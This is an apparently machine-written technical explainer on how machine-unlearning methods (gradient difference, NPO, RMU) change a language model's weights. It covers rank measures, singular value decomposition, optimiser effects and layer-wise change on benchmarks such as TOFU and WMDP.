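# What unlearning changes in a language model's weights: layers, rank and singular directions

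## Background: unlearning, weight differences and measures of rank

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. What it learns in training is stored in its weights, which are billions of numbers arranged in matrices. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove part of that learning, such as a private person's details, a copyrighted book, or knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Most methods work by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on a new objective. This produces a second set of weights with the same shapes as the first, and subtracting one set from the other gives a weight difference. Anyone who has both models can measure, without writing test questions, how large the difference is, which layers hold most of it, and whether it is spread over many directions or concentrated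 in a few. It is harder to say what those measurements reveal about the forgetting, and the answer depends on some definitions.

### The retrained model as the reference

The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the data on which the model should behave as before. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) states the usual goal, which is that the unlearned model should behave like a retrained model, meaning one trained only on the retain set. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) says that the distribution of models an unlearning algorithm produces should be indistinguishable from the distribution that retraining produces. Training is partly random, for example in the order of the data, so retraining can produce different models, and there is no single correct set of weights.

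A model that replies "I don't know" to everything is useless, but it would pass a test that checked only whether the model had stopped answering. Unnatural ignorance of a text can also reveal that the model was trained on it. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) checks for such traces with membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a text was in the training data from the model's loss on it (how badly the model predicts it). A low loss suggests that the text was in the training data. So does a loss far above the model's loss on comparable text that it never saw, which *MUSE* calls over-unlearning. The paper scores a method by how much the attack's success on the unlearned model differs from its success on the retrained one. Of the eight methods it tested on 7-billion-parameter models, only one avoided severe leakage.

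Approximate unlearning exists because retraining a large model for every deletion request takes too much compute. A benchmark can, however, be designed so that the retrained reference model takes little compute to produce. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) do this with 200 fictitious authors and 20 question-answer pairs about each, all written by GPT-4. They fine-tune a model on all the pairs and then apply an unlearning method to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. The reference is the same base model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors. A statistical test compares how strongly the unlearned and reference models favour true over false answers about the forgotten authors. A high p-value counts as good forgetting because it means the test found no significant difference between the models. MUSE uses real text instead, from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, and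 evaluates six properties, including verbatim recall and how well a method handles a series of deletion requests.

The third common benchmark, WMDP, has no retrained model for comparison. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses about four thousand multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Models learn this knowledge during pretraining from documents scattered through a huge corpus, so the target is chance accuracy on these questions (25% with four options) and little loss on general tests such as MMLU, which covers a broad range of academic subjects.

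Because of this difference, weight measurements on TOFU can show whether unlearning moved the weights towards the retrained model's, while those on WMDP can only show how the weights moved. The benchmarks also differ in how models acquire the knowledge. Models learn TOFU's facts in five passes of fine-tuning just before the unlearning, which changes the weights only modestly, so results from TOFU may not carry over to knowledge that a model picked up in pretraining. TOFU models are nevertheless the easiest to study, partly because *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a shared code base for unlearning methods and metrics, came with all the model checkpoints that its developers evaluated.

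Most studies report behavioural forgetting, whether or not they use a retrained model. Behavioural forgetting is a fall in the unlearned model's measured ability to produce the target knowledge, regardless of what remains inside the model.

### Three objectives

Three training objectives come up again and again, and Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, write them in one notation. Let $\pi_w(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $w$ gives to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. The original weights are $w_0$, the forget and retain sets are $D_f$ and $D_r$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the retain set counts. Gradient difference (GD) is then

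$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_w(y\mid x)\big]\;-\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log \pi_w(y\mid x)\big].$$

Gradient difference (GD) trains the model to make forget-set answers less probable while keeping retain-set answers probable. The forget term has no lower bound, because a log-probability can keep falling indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues found that the forget term alone, known as gradient ascent, soon ruins a model. They attribute this "catastrophic collapse" to the gradient, which keeps roughly its full size even after the model has stopped giving an answer, so each further step moves the weights about as far as the one before. The retain term restrains this in GD, but the size of a GD weight difference probably still depends a good deal on when the experimenter stopped training.

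Negative preference optimisation (NPO) replaces the forget term with a bounded one:

$$\min_w\; \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_{w_0}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

NPO pushes the probability of each forget-set answer below the probability that the original model gave it, and eases off as the ratio $r$ of the new probability to the original falls. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$, a factor that starts at 1 and goes to 0 as the answer disappears. The factor can fall slowly. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Lee and colleagues used, it is still two thirds for an answer that has become a thousand times less likely. Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO turns into gradient ascent as $\beta$ goes to 0, so at small $\beta$ it is best thought of as gradient ascent that gradually weakens.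 Most comparisons, including *TULIP* (2026), add GD's retain term to NPO.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) leaves the output probabilities alone and works on the hidden state $h^{(\ell)}_w(x)$, the vector that comes out of layer $\ell$ for each token:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\|h^{(\ell)}_w(x)-c\,u\|_2^2\big]\;+\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\|h^{(\ell)}_w(x)-h^{(\ell)}_{w_0}(x)\|_2^2\big].$$

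Here $u$ is a random direction, fixed in advance, and $c$ sets its length. RMU pushes the hidden states for forget-set text towards a meaningless vector and keeps those for retain-set text where they were. The method comes from the WMDP project. In one version of their paper, Li and colleagues call it CUT and replace the random direction with one computed from paired "novice" and "expert" prompts. They compute the loss at a single layer $\ell$ and update only layers $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$, so finding such an update in three adjacent layers is not evidence about where the knowledge was.

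The objectives also differ in how much of the targeted knowledge they remove and how well they preserve other abilities. Choi and colleagues ran all three on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model that starts at 64% on WMDP's biosecurity questions and 59% on MMLU. With the standard optimiser, GD lowered biosecurity to 29% but also lowered MMLU to 45%. RMU lowered biosecurity to 31% and kept MMLU at 54%. NPO also kept MMLU at 54%, but left biosecurity at 51%. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025), Zephyr-7B answered a forget-set prompt with garbled, half-coherent fragments after RMU, and with long runs of punctuation and nonsense after NPO. A model that had never read about the subject would presumably write fluent but wrong answers. So the weight difference in these cases includes some damage to the model's ability to write ordinary language, along with whatever removed the knowledge.

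### The matrices of a transformer block

All these models are transformers, stacks of blocks with the same layout. Each token has a running vector of $d$ numbers, the residual stream, and each block adds to it twice. If $X$ is the stream as it enters a block, $H$ the stream halfway through and $X'$ the stream as it leaves, then

$$H = X + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(X)), \qquad X' = H + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(H)),$$

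where Norm rescales every vector to a standard size.

Attention carries information between tokens using four matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. The value matrix extracts the information that passes between them, and the attention output matrix maps the result to the vector that is added to the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each token separately. Its up-projection maps the stream to a wider layer of hidden units, and its down-projection maps those units back to $d$ numbers. Llama and many other current models have a third MLP matrix, the gate, which takes the same input as the up-projection.

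Only the attention output matrix and the down-projection write to the residual stream, while the query, key, value and up-projection matrices read from it. A change to a writing matrix directly alters what is added to the stream, which every later block can read. A change to a reading matrix affects the stream only through the rest of its block, for instance by shifting attention to another token or activating other hidden units. Two changes of equal size can therefore have quite different effects.

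### How large a weight difference is

For a matrix $W$ of the original model and its counterpart $W'$ in the unlearned model, the weight difference is $\Delta W = W' - W$. The usual measure of its size is the Frobenius norm,

$$\|\Delta W\|_F = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i,j} \Delta W_{ij}^2}.$$

Matrices differ in scale, so the relative change $\|\Delta W\|_F / \|W\|_F$ is a fairer measure for comparing layers than $\|\Delta W\|_F$ alone. A relative change of 0.01 means that the norm of the edit is one hundredth of the norm of the original matrix.

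The Frobenius norm doesn't show how the change is arranged. If every entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a normal size for a 7-billion-parameter model, moves by 0.001, the norm of the change is 4.1 whether the entries move up or down. If the signs are random, the change maps an input vector of length 1 to an output of length at most about 0.13. If every entry moves up, an input of length 1 in one particular direction gives an output of length 4.1, about 32 times as long.

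The singular value decomposition (SVD) separates these cases. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces in order of size:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

The $v_i$ are mutually orthogonal input directions, and the $u_i$ are mutually orthogonal output directions. Each piece multiplies the input's component along $v_i$ by the singular value $\sigma_i$ and sends the result out along $u_i$. In the down-projection, $u_i$ is a direction in the residual stream and $v_i$ is a pattern over the MLP's hidden units. In the up-projection, $u_i$ is the pattern over hidden units and $v_i$ is the residual-stream direction. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the $\sigma_i^2$, so each piece contributes $\sigma_i^2$ to it. The largest singular value is the maximum factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector.

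### Three measures of rank

The exact rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. It is nearly useless for weight differences because a tiny change in the entries can change it, which is why Ipsen and Saibaba (2024) call it ill-posed in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*. Rounding the weights to 16 bits when saving them is enough to change the rank. The exception is an update whose construction limits its rank, as with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains the update as a product of two thin matrices.

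The stable rank compares the whole spectrum with its largest member:

$$\mathrm{srank}(\Delta W) = \frac{\|\Delta W\|_F^2}{\sigma_1^2} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

The stable rank of a nonzero matrix lies between 1 and its exact rank, and small changes to the matrix barely affect it. It is the reciprocal of the first singular component's share of the squared Frobenius norm, so a stable rank of 2 means that this component accounts for half of the squared norm.

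Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a measure that takes in the whole shape of the spectrum. Divide each singular value by the sum of them all, $p_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$, treat the results as probabilities, and take the exponential of their entropy:

$$\mathrm{erank}(\Delta W) = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

Suppose a weight difference has singular values 10, 3 and 1. Its exact rank is 3. The squares add up to 110, so the stable rank is 110/100 = 1.1, and the first piece holds 91% of the squared norm. To find the effective rank, we divide the singular values by their sum, 14, which gives 0.71, 0.21 and 0.07. The entropy of these values is 0.76, and its exponential, the effective rank, is about 2.1. If the singular values were 1, 1 and 1, all three ranks would be 3 and the first piece would hold a third of the squared norm.

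Three singular values make the disagreement look mild. Larger matrices leave room for much more of it:

| Singular values | Exact rank | Stable rank | Effective rank | First piece's share of squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 3, 1 | 3 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 91% |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 33% |
| 1, ½, ¼ and so on, 100 values | 100 | 1.3 | 4 | 75% |
| 10, then 0.1 a thousand times | 1,001 | 1.1 | 724 | 91% |

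The spectra in the top and bottom rows have the same Frobenius norm, stable rank and share in the first piece, but the bottom row's effective rank is over 300 times higher. This is because the stable rank squares the singular values, which shrinks the thousand small ones to almost nothing, while the effective rank uses them unsquared, and their sum is ten times the large one. The stable rank can never exceed the effective rank, as *ER-LoRA* (2025) notes, but it can be far lower. The stable rank also can't be read as a count of pieces, because removing the largest piece from the bottom row raises it from 1.1 to 1,000, even though the matrix then has one piece fewer.

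A claim that a matrix has "low rank" is unclear unless it names the measure, and the names themselves are used inconsistently. Ipsen and Saibaba point out that the stable rank is also called "effective rank" and "numerical rank". *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) describes families of effective rank that start from the singular values and others that start from their squares. Using squared values in the entropy measure changes the 2.1 in the top row to 1.4 and the 724 in the bottom row to 2.5. *MLoRA* (2026) distinguishes the entropy measure from the participation ratio $(\sum_i\sigma_i^2)^2/\sum_i\sigma_i^4$, which is 1.2 for the worked example.

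### Whether the large part of the change is the part that matters

The largest part of a weight change need not be the part that causes the forgetting, even when one layer contains most of the change or a single piece holds 91% of its squared norm.

A piece of $\Delta W$ acts only on inputs that have some component along its $v_i$, so even a large piece has little effect on forget-set prompts if its input direction rarely occurs in them. $\Delta W$ also includes the effects of the retain term and, as the runs of punctuation suggest, damage to the model. The optimiser also affects the size of $\Delta W$. Choi and colleagues point out that AdamW, the usual choice, without its running averages and weight decay, moves every entry up or down by the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. Under this simplified rule, a matrix with little bearing on the forget set moves as far as one that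 matters a great deal.

Their RMU runs with AdamW also suggest this. The early and middle blocks, where the gradients of the forget and retain terms disagreed most at the start, got relatively little of the update. This evidence isn't decisive, because disagreement between gradients is only a guess at where a selective edit should go.

Determining which parts of the update cause the forgetting requires an intervention. One can restore the original weights in a single layer, or remove a single piece of $\Delta W$, and test whether the knowledge returns. One can also add that piece alone to the original model and test whether the model forgets. A piece may be enough to cause forgetting by itself, but removing it may restore nothing because the rest of the update also causes the forgetting.

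## What the mathematics of training predicts about the update

The weight difference from fine-tuning is a sum of training steps, each of which is a gradient reshaped by an optimiser. The gradient and the optimiser both affect the singular values of this difference, and some of their effects would appear whatever text the forget set contained. It helps to know these effects before interpreting a measured spectrum.

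### The gradient as a sum over tokens

Take a single weight matrix $W$ that maps an input $a_t$ for token $t$ to an output $y_t = W a_t$. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to that output. Raising the entry $W_{ij}$ by a small amount $\epsilon$ raises output $i$ by $\epsilon\,a_{t,j}$, which changes the loss by about $\epsilon\,g_{t,i}\,a_{t,j}$. Adding this up over the $T$ tokens of a batch gives

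$$G = \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\,a_t^{\top}.$$

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) writes MLP updates in this form so that its unlearning method can filter the inputs and the output gradients separately.

Each term is an outer product, a rank-one matrix whose columns are all multiples of $g_t$. The rank of $G$ is therefore at most $T$, and never more than the smaller dimension of the matrix. For example, the gradient from a batch of 32 question-answer pairs of 40 tokens each has rank at most 1,280, while a square attention matrix in Llama-3.2-1B can have rank up to 2,048. But two such batches raise the token bound to 2,560, and unlearning runs usually take many more than two steps, so the token count puts almost no limit on the rank of a finished update.

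The similarity of the per-token terms $g_t a_t^{\top}$ in the gradient matters more than their number. If every token had the same output gradient $g$, the sum would be $g\,(\sum_t a_t)^{\top}$, which has rank one however many tokens there are. The same happens if every token has the same input. In real batches the terms are partly similar, so a gradient can have a high exact rank but a low stable rank.

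The objective determines the output gradients. GD and NPO both act on the log-probabilities of the forget-set answers, so for a given model and batch they produce the same outer products, except that NPO multiplies the terms from each answer by a factor specific to that answer. This factor starts at 1, so the first NPO step is identical to the first GD step if the retain terms match. Any difference in shape between the two weight updates must develop in later steps, as some answers lose probability faster than others.

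### What the optimiser does to the gradient

Plain gradient descent would subtract a small multiple of $G$ and keep its singular directions. AdamW instead divides a running average of the gradient, entry by entry, by the square root of a running average of its square. Its simplified form keeps only the sign of each entry, which can change the rank:

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}5&3&1\\3&1&-1\\1&-1&-3\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathrm{sign}(G)=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&-1\\1&-1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

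In $G$ the first and third rows add up to twice the second, so the rank is 2. The rows of the sign matrix are linearly independent, so its rank is 3. Taking signs changes the singular values from 6.6, 3.6 and 0 to 2, 2 and 1, and raises the stable rank from 1.3 to 2.25. The forget set does not cause this increase.

Taking signs can also lower the rank, since any matrix with only positive entries becomes a matrix of ones, which has rank 1. A rank-1 gradient stays rank 1, because the sign of $g a^{\top}$ is $\mathrm{sign}(g)\,\mathrm{sign}(a)^{\top}$. But for a large gradient with many directions and mixed signs, taking signs seems more likely to raise the rank. The running averages in real AdamW weaken the effect, because an entry whose gradient keeps changing sign between batches moves less than one whose gradient keeps the same sign.

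Choi and colleagues propose a different step, and their derivation also shows where the sign rule comes from. They look for the change that minimises

$$\langle G,\Delta W\rangle+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\Delta W\|^2.$$

The first term, the sum of the products of matching entries, is the predicted change in the loss. The second penalises large steps, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. The best step depends on how we measure its size. If the size is the largest change in any single entry, the best step is a multiple of $-\mathrm{sign}(G)$.

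Suppose the size is instead the largest singular value. Write $\Delta W=-cT$, where $c\ge 0$ and the largest singular value of $T$ is 1, and write the gradient as $G=\sum_i\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$. Then

$$\langle G,T\rangle=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i^{\top}Tv_i\;\le\;\sum_i\sigma_i,$$

because $T$ cannot lengthen a vector, so no $u_i^{\top}Tv_i$ exceeds 1. The choice $T=\sum_i u_i v_i^{\top}=UV^{\top}$ reaches this bound. It remains to minimise $-c\sum_i\sigma_i+\lambda c^2/2$, which gives $c=\sum_i\sigma_i/\lambda$ and therefore

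$$\Delta W=-\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i}{\lambda}\,UV^{\top}.$$

This spectral step keeps the gradient's singular directions and makes all the nonzero singular values equal. Its stable rank therefore equals the gradient's exact rank, the highest stable rank a matrix of that rank can have. In the example above, the stable rank would be 2.

Choi and colleagues argue that the largest singular value is the natural measure of a step's size because a transformer rescales each token's vector to a standard size before multiplying it by the query, key, value and up-projection matrices. When inputs have a fixed size, the step's largest singular value determines how far it can move the output. The attention output matrix and the down-projection receive inputs that vary in size, but Choi and colleagues point out that rescaling the inputs changes only the length of the best step, not its direction. They extend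 the argument to a whole network by penalising only the layer that moves most. Every layer with a nonzero gradient then moves equally far, after adjusting for matrix shape. So this theory, like the sign rule, predicts a layer profile that doesn't depend on where the knowledge is.

Computing an SVD for every matrix at every step would take too long, so the experiments use three optimisers that approximate $UV^{\top}$. Muon scales its running average of the gradient to Frobenius norm 1 and then repeatedly applies $X\leftarrow\tfrac32X-\tfrac12XX^{\top}X$, which sends each singular value $s$ to $\tfrac32s-\tfrac12s^3$. This pushes nonzero values towards 1 and leaves zeros at zero. Choi and colleagues use five repetitions, which raise a singular value of 0.01 to only about 0.08, so the small singular values are still far from equal. KLShampoo multiplies the gradient on both sides by matrices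 estimated from past gradients. SOAP uses similar matrices to choose rotated coordinates, in which it applies Adam's rule.

LoRA limits the rank before training starts. It writes the update as $\Delta W=BA$, where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. Every column of $\Delta W$ is then a combination of the $r$ columns of $B$, so the rank is at most $r$. This limit holds for any loss, data or optimiser, including sign descent, because the optimiser changes only $B$ and $A$. With $r=8$, a 2,048 by 2,048 update has at most 8 nonzero singular values and 0.8% as many trainable parameters as the full matrix. The low rank of a LoRA update therefore reflects only the experimenter's choice of $r$, though the distribution of its nonzero singular values could still be informative.

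### RMU's predicted rank-one update

RMU is the objective whose gradient most clearly predicts a particular shape. In the target block, the hidden state of token $t$ is $h_t=m_t+Wz_t$, where $m_t$ is the residual stream halfway through the block, $W$ is the down-projection and $z_t$ holds the activations of the MLP's hidden units. RMU's forget loss is the squared distance between $h_t$ and the target $c\,u$, so its gradient with respect to $h_t$ is $2(h_t-cu)$. Up to a constant from averaging over the batch, the gradient for the down-projection is

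$$G_f=2\sum_t (h_t-cu)\,z_t^{\top}=2\sum_t h_t z_t^{\top}-2c\,u\Big(\sum_t z_t\Big)^{\top}.$$

The last term has rank one. Its output direction is $u$ and its input direction is the summed activation of the hidden units. If $cu$ is much longer than the hidden states, this term dominates and the whole gradient is close to rank one. The retain term doesn't change this at first, because its gradient is zero until the hidden states of the retain set move.

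The published values of $c$ vary widely. In a grid search with RMU at layer 7, *FALCON* (2025) selected 6.5 for Zephyr-7B and 40 for Yi-6B. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025), which also targets layer 7, uses 10 for one forget set and 15 for another. Choi and colleagues use 2 at the seventh block of their Llama models. Since $u$ is a unit vector, $c$ is the length of the target. Whether that length dominates depends on the length of the hidden states, which differs between models and layers.

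Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) found in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that RMU's forget loss fails to converge when the hidden states are longer than $c$, which makes the method weaker in middle and late layers. Where RMU works well at layer 7, the hidden states there are probably not much longer than $c$. This is only an indirect check on the rank-one argument, which needs the hidden states to be negligible compared with the target. A hidden state half as long as the target would be short enough for the loss to converge but far from negligible. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, sets the target's length to $\beta$ times the length of the original model's hidden state, so at the start of training the rank-one argument needs $\beta$ to be much larger than 1.

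The gradient could also be close to rank one if the hidden states of the forget set share a large common part $\bar h$, because $h_t-cu$ would then point roughly the same way for every token even when $c$ is small. The output direction would then be $\bar h-cu$ instead of $u$.

The prediction of a rank-one update therefore applies to one matrix early in training. As the hidden states approach the target, the part of $h_t-cu$ that all tokens share shrinks, and the retain term and the differences between tokens account for more of the gradient. AdamW gives these later, smaller gradients nearly as much influence as the first ones. The prediction is also weaker for earlier blocks, because the gradient reaches them through attention and MLP layers that transform it differently for each token. Blocks after the target receive no gradient, even if every parameter is trainable, because RMU's loss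 doesn't depend on them.

The way RMU draws $u$ complicates looking for it in the singular directions. According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), the entries of $u$ come from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, so all of them are positive. Two vectors drawn this way have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, whereas unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a similarity near 0. If $cu$ dominates, the sign rule turns every entry of $u$ into 1, so the first step would have the same output direction whichever $u$ RMU drew. Two RMU runs on unrelated subjects could therefore share their largest output direction, and this would not be evidence about the knowledge they removed.

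### The same objective with different optimisers

Choi and colleagues tested how much the optimiser matters by using five optimisers with the same objectives and data. They compared Muon, KLShampoo, SOAP, AdamW and Sophia, which scales each entry of the update by an estimate of the loss's curvature. On TOFU, they trained the 1B and 3B versions of Llama-3.2 for ten passes over the data with three random seeds, and tuned the learning rate separately for each optimiser. The aggregate score is the harmonic mean of three measures: how little of the forgotten answers remains, how closely membership inference results match those of the retrained model, and how well the model still answers other questions.

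| Objective | Optimiser | 1B, 5% forgotten | 1B, 10% | 3B, 5% | 3B, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD | AdamW | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| GD | Sophia | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| GD | SOAP | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| NPO | AdamW | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| NPO | Sophia | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| NPO | SOAP | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| RMU | AdamW | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
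| RMU | Sophia | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| RMU | SOAP | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Retrained model | | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The gap is largest for GD when the 3B model has to forget 10% of the authors. With AdamW, the model hardly forgot. When asked about the themes of one invented author's books, it repeated the original answer almost word for word. With SOAP, it forgot, but its utility score fell from 0.63 to 0.48.

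Much of the gap between AdamW and SOAP for NPO seems to arise because AdamW needs more steps. On the 1B model, AdamW scores far below SOAP at 5%, where the run has about 63 steps, but matches it at 10%, where the run has about 125. When Choi and colleagues gave AdamW extra training time to make up for SOAP's slower steps, NPO with AdamW came close to SOAP's score, but GD with AdamW collapsed and RMU with AdamW slowly lost utility.

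In Choi and colleagues' full results, SOAP beats both AdamW and Sophia in 16 of 18 settings, although they write that it does so in every one. Both exceptions occur with 1% of the authors to forget, and the gaps are small. For RMU on the 3B model, AdamW scores 0.717 and SOAP 0.714, and for NPO on the 1B model, Sophia scores 0.649 and SOAP 0.645.

Their claim that RMU with SOAP is indistinguishable from the retrained model on the 3B model at 5% is harder to accept. The aggregate scores are nearly equal, but the privacy score is 0.85, against 1.00 for the retrained model, so membership inference still separates the two. In the 10% runs, a model unlearned with the same combination answered a question about an invented author's genre with a broken sentence about a "house".

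Some effects of the objective also appeared with every optimiser. In the 10% runs on the 3B model, all five GD versions named someone other than Eugene O'Neill as the author of *Long Day's Journey Into Night*, and named Australia instead of New Zealand as the first country to give women the vote. All five NPO versions correctly named New Zealand.

On WMDP, replacing AdamW with SOAP clearly helped GD and NPO. With GD, it raised Zephyr-7B's MMLU accuracy by about six points, to 51%, and hardly changed biosecurity accuracy. With NPO, it lowered biosecurity accuracy by ten points, to 41%, and raised MMLU accuracy slightly, to 56%. With RMU, the changes were about one percentage point or less, which is roughly the variation between seeds.

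Results on RWKU, a benchmark for removing facts about famous people, were more mixed for Llama-3-8B. The original model scores 0.69 on the targeted facts and 0.82 on closely related ones that it should keep. RMU kept more of the related facts with SOAP than with AdamW (0.59 against 0.46) at a similar level of forgetting. GD also kept more of them with SOAP (0.65 against 0.57), but forgot slightly less. NPO forgot much more with SOAP (scoring 0.20 against 0.33 on the targeted facts) and kept slightly less of the related facts.

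The optimiser also changed how the update was distributed across blocks. For RMU, Choi and colleagues averaged the Frobenius norm of each block's change per step. SOAP put more of the update than AdamW into the early and middle blocks, where the forget and retain gradients conflicted most, and especially into the first block. It also moved the hidden states of forget-set text further from their original positions than AdamW did, but moved those of retain-set text about as far.

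A pure sign rule would have moved matrices of the same shape equally far in every block that receives a gradient. AdamW's updates were uneven across blocks, so the sign rule must leave out something important. The running averages are the most likely cause, because they would shrink the steps in blocks whose gradients change sign from batch to batch.

When the 1B model was trained with NPO, the cumulative movement of the down-projection at layer 1 was large under every optimiser. At layers 7 and 15, the other two layers measured, the spectral optimisers made only small corrections, while AdamW and Sophia took longer paths to a similar or higher loss. The distribution of a weight difference across layers, which later measurements compare between methods, therefore depends partly on the optimiser.

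The spectral optimisers also did better in a relearning test. Choi and colleagues made the model unlearn 10% of the authors in the dataset, then fine-tuned it on a random tenth of the forgotten question-answer pairs. They measured extraction strength, which is high when the model can complete an answer from a short opening. Extraction strength ended lower with SOAP than with AdamW for all three objectives. It ended lowest for NPO under either optimiser, and it rebounded more sharply for RMU with AdamW than for RMU with SOAP. They suggest that a larger shift in the hidden states takes more training to undo. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the size of the shift separately from the optimiser.

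### From single steps to the finished update

Choi and colleagues report results on gradients, steps and behaviour in these experiments, but no singular values for the finished weight difference, and one can't simply infer those from the spectra of the individual steps. If 125 steps of equal size each have a flat spectrum, a component that recurs in every step grows 125-fold, while one whose sign varies at random between batches grows only about 11-fold, the square root of 125. Flat steps can therefore add up to a weight difference with a few dominant components, and rank-one steps in different directions can add up to one of high rank.

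The gradients themselves have matrix structure. Choi and colleagues estimated how the entries of a gradient vary together in the 1B model, and compared this with the best approximation built from one matrix for the input side and one for the output side. For GD, the cosine similarity was above 0.7 in every block they examined, and they found similar structure for NPO and RMU. The estimates implicit in AdamW and Sophia, which treat each entry separately, had cosine similarities near zero. The matrix structure fits the outer-product formula, in which entries in the same row share a component of $g_t$ and entries in the same column share a component of $a_t$. But the formula holds for any training loss, so the structure is not specific to unlearning.

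In one test, Choi and colleagues controlled the spectrum of the steps directly. They took the running average of the gradient, raised its singular values to a power $p$ between 0 and 1, and rescaled the result to a fixed size. The spectrum is unchanged at $p=1$ and flat at $p=0$. On the 1B model with 10% of the authors to forget, average utility rose as the spectrum became flatter, most of all for GD, but also for NPO and for ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set, where there was nothing to forget. They acknowledge that they haven't separated a benefit specific to unlearning from a general improvement in optimisation.

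The rank of an unlearning update thus reflects the optimiser and the objective as well as the knowledge removed. If an RMU update made with AdamW has a lower stable rank than a GD update made with Muon, that is no reason to think the first forget set held simpler knowledge. A fairer comparison would keep the objective, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and number of steps the same, and change only the forget set.

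## How much each layer and module changes

Two studies from early 2026 plot how far each layer's weights move in unlearning, and both find larger changes in later layers. This pattern may be a feature of fine-tuning rather than evidence that forgetting happens late in the network. One study measured a change that came from teaching a model facts, and the other compared methods that ran at different learning rates.

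### Attention matrices on TOFU

Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, use task arithmetic, a method that unlearns by subtraction. They take a pretrained model that has never seen TOFU's invented authors, fine-tune it on the forget set alone, and record how its weights change. They then subtract this change, the task vector, from the original model, which knows all the authors:

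$$w_{\text{unlearned}} = w_0 - (w_{\text{forget}} - w_{\text{pre}}).$$

Here $w_{\text{pre}}$ are the pretrained weights and $w_{\text{forget}}$ are the weights after fine-tuning on the forget set.

The forget set for 1% of TOFU is 40 question-answer pairs about two authors, and the fine-tuning passes over them 20 times. Cai and colleagues drew heat maps of the task vector for the query, key and value matrices in the first two, middle two and last two of Llama-3.2-1B's 16 layers. The entries are larger in deeper layers, and the researchers conclude that the change "induced by unlearning" also grows with depth.

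This is right for their own method, because its weight difference is the task vector with the sign reversed. But the task vector is the weight change from training a pretrained model on data about two authors. It doesn't depend on the original model or the retain set, and no step in making it lowers the probability of a forget-set answer. GD and NPO start from a model that can already give the answers and lower the probability of those answers, so they follow different gradients. Their updates may also grow with depth, but a task vector can't show whether they do. The heat maps also can't show how attention compares with the MLP, because they leave out the MLP matrices and the attention output matrix.

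The task vector also contains more than facts about the two authors. Subtracting it made the model forget those facts, but halved the model's extraction strength on the authors it was supposed to remember. Fine-tuning on any of TOFU's authors probably teaches the model the length and phrasing of TOFU's answers, and the subtraction would remove that for every author.

To limit the damage, Cai and colleagues tried shrinking the task vector. One way was to halve every entry. Another was to multiply each entry by its own factor,

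$$\frac{|g_f|^{\tau}}{|g_f|^{\tau}+|g_r|^{\tau}},$$

where $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the forget-set and retain-set losses for that entry. An entry that matters mainly to the retain set gets a factor near 0, so it hardly changes. The table gives extraction strength on the 1B model, with $\tau=2$ for the separate factors.

| Change to the original model | Forget set, 1% | Retain set, 1% | Forget set, 10% | Retain set, 10% |
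|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.743 | 0.737 | 0.706 | 0.737 |
| Subtract the whole task vector | 0.081 | 0.358 | 0.046 | 0.114 |
| Subtract half of it | 0.116 | 0.611 | 0.082 | 0.309 |
| Subtract it with separate factors | 0.085 | 0.600 | 0.077 | 0.295 |
| Retrained model | 0.069 | 0.751 | 0.059 | 0.746 |

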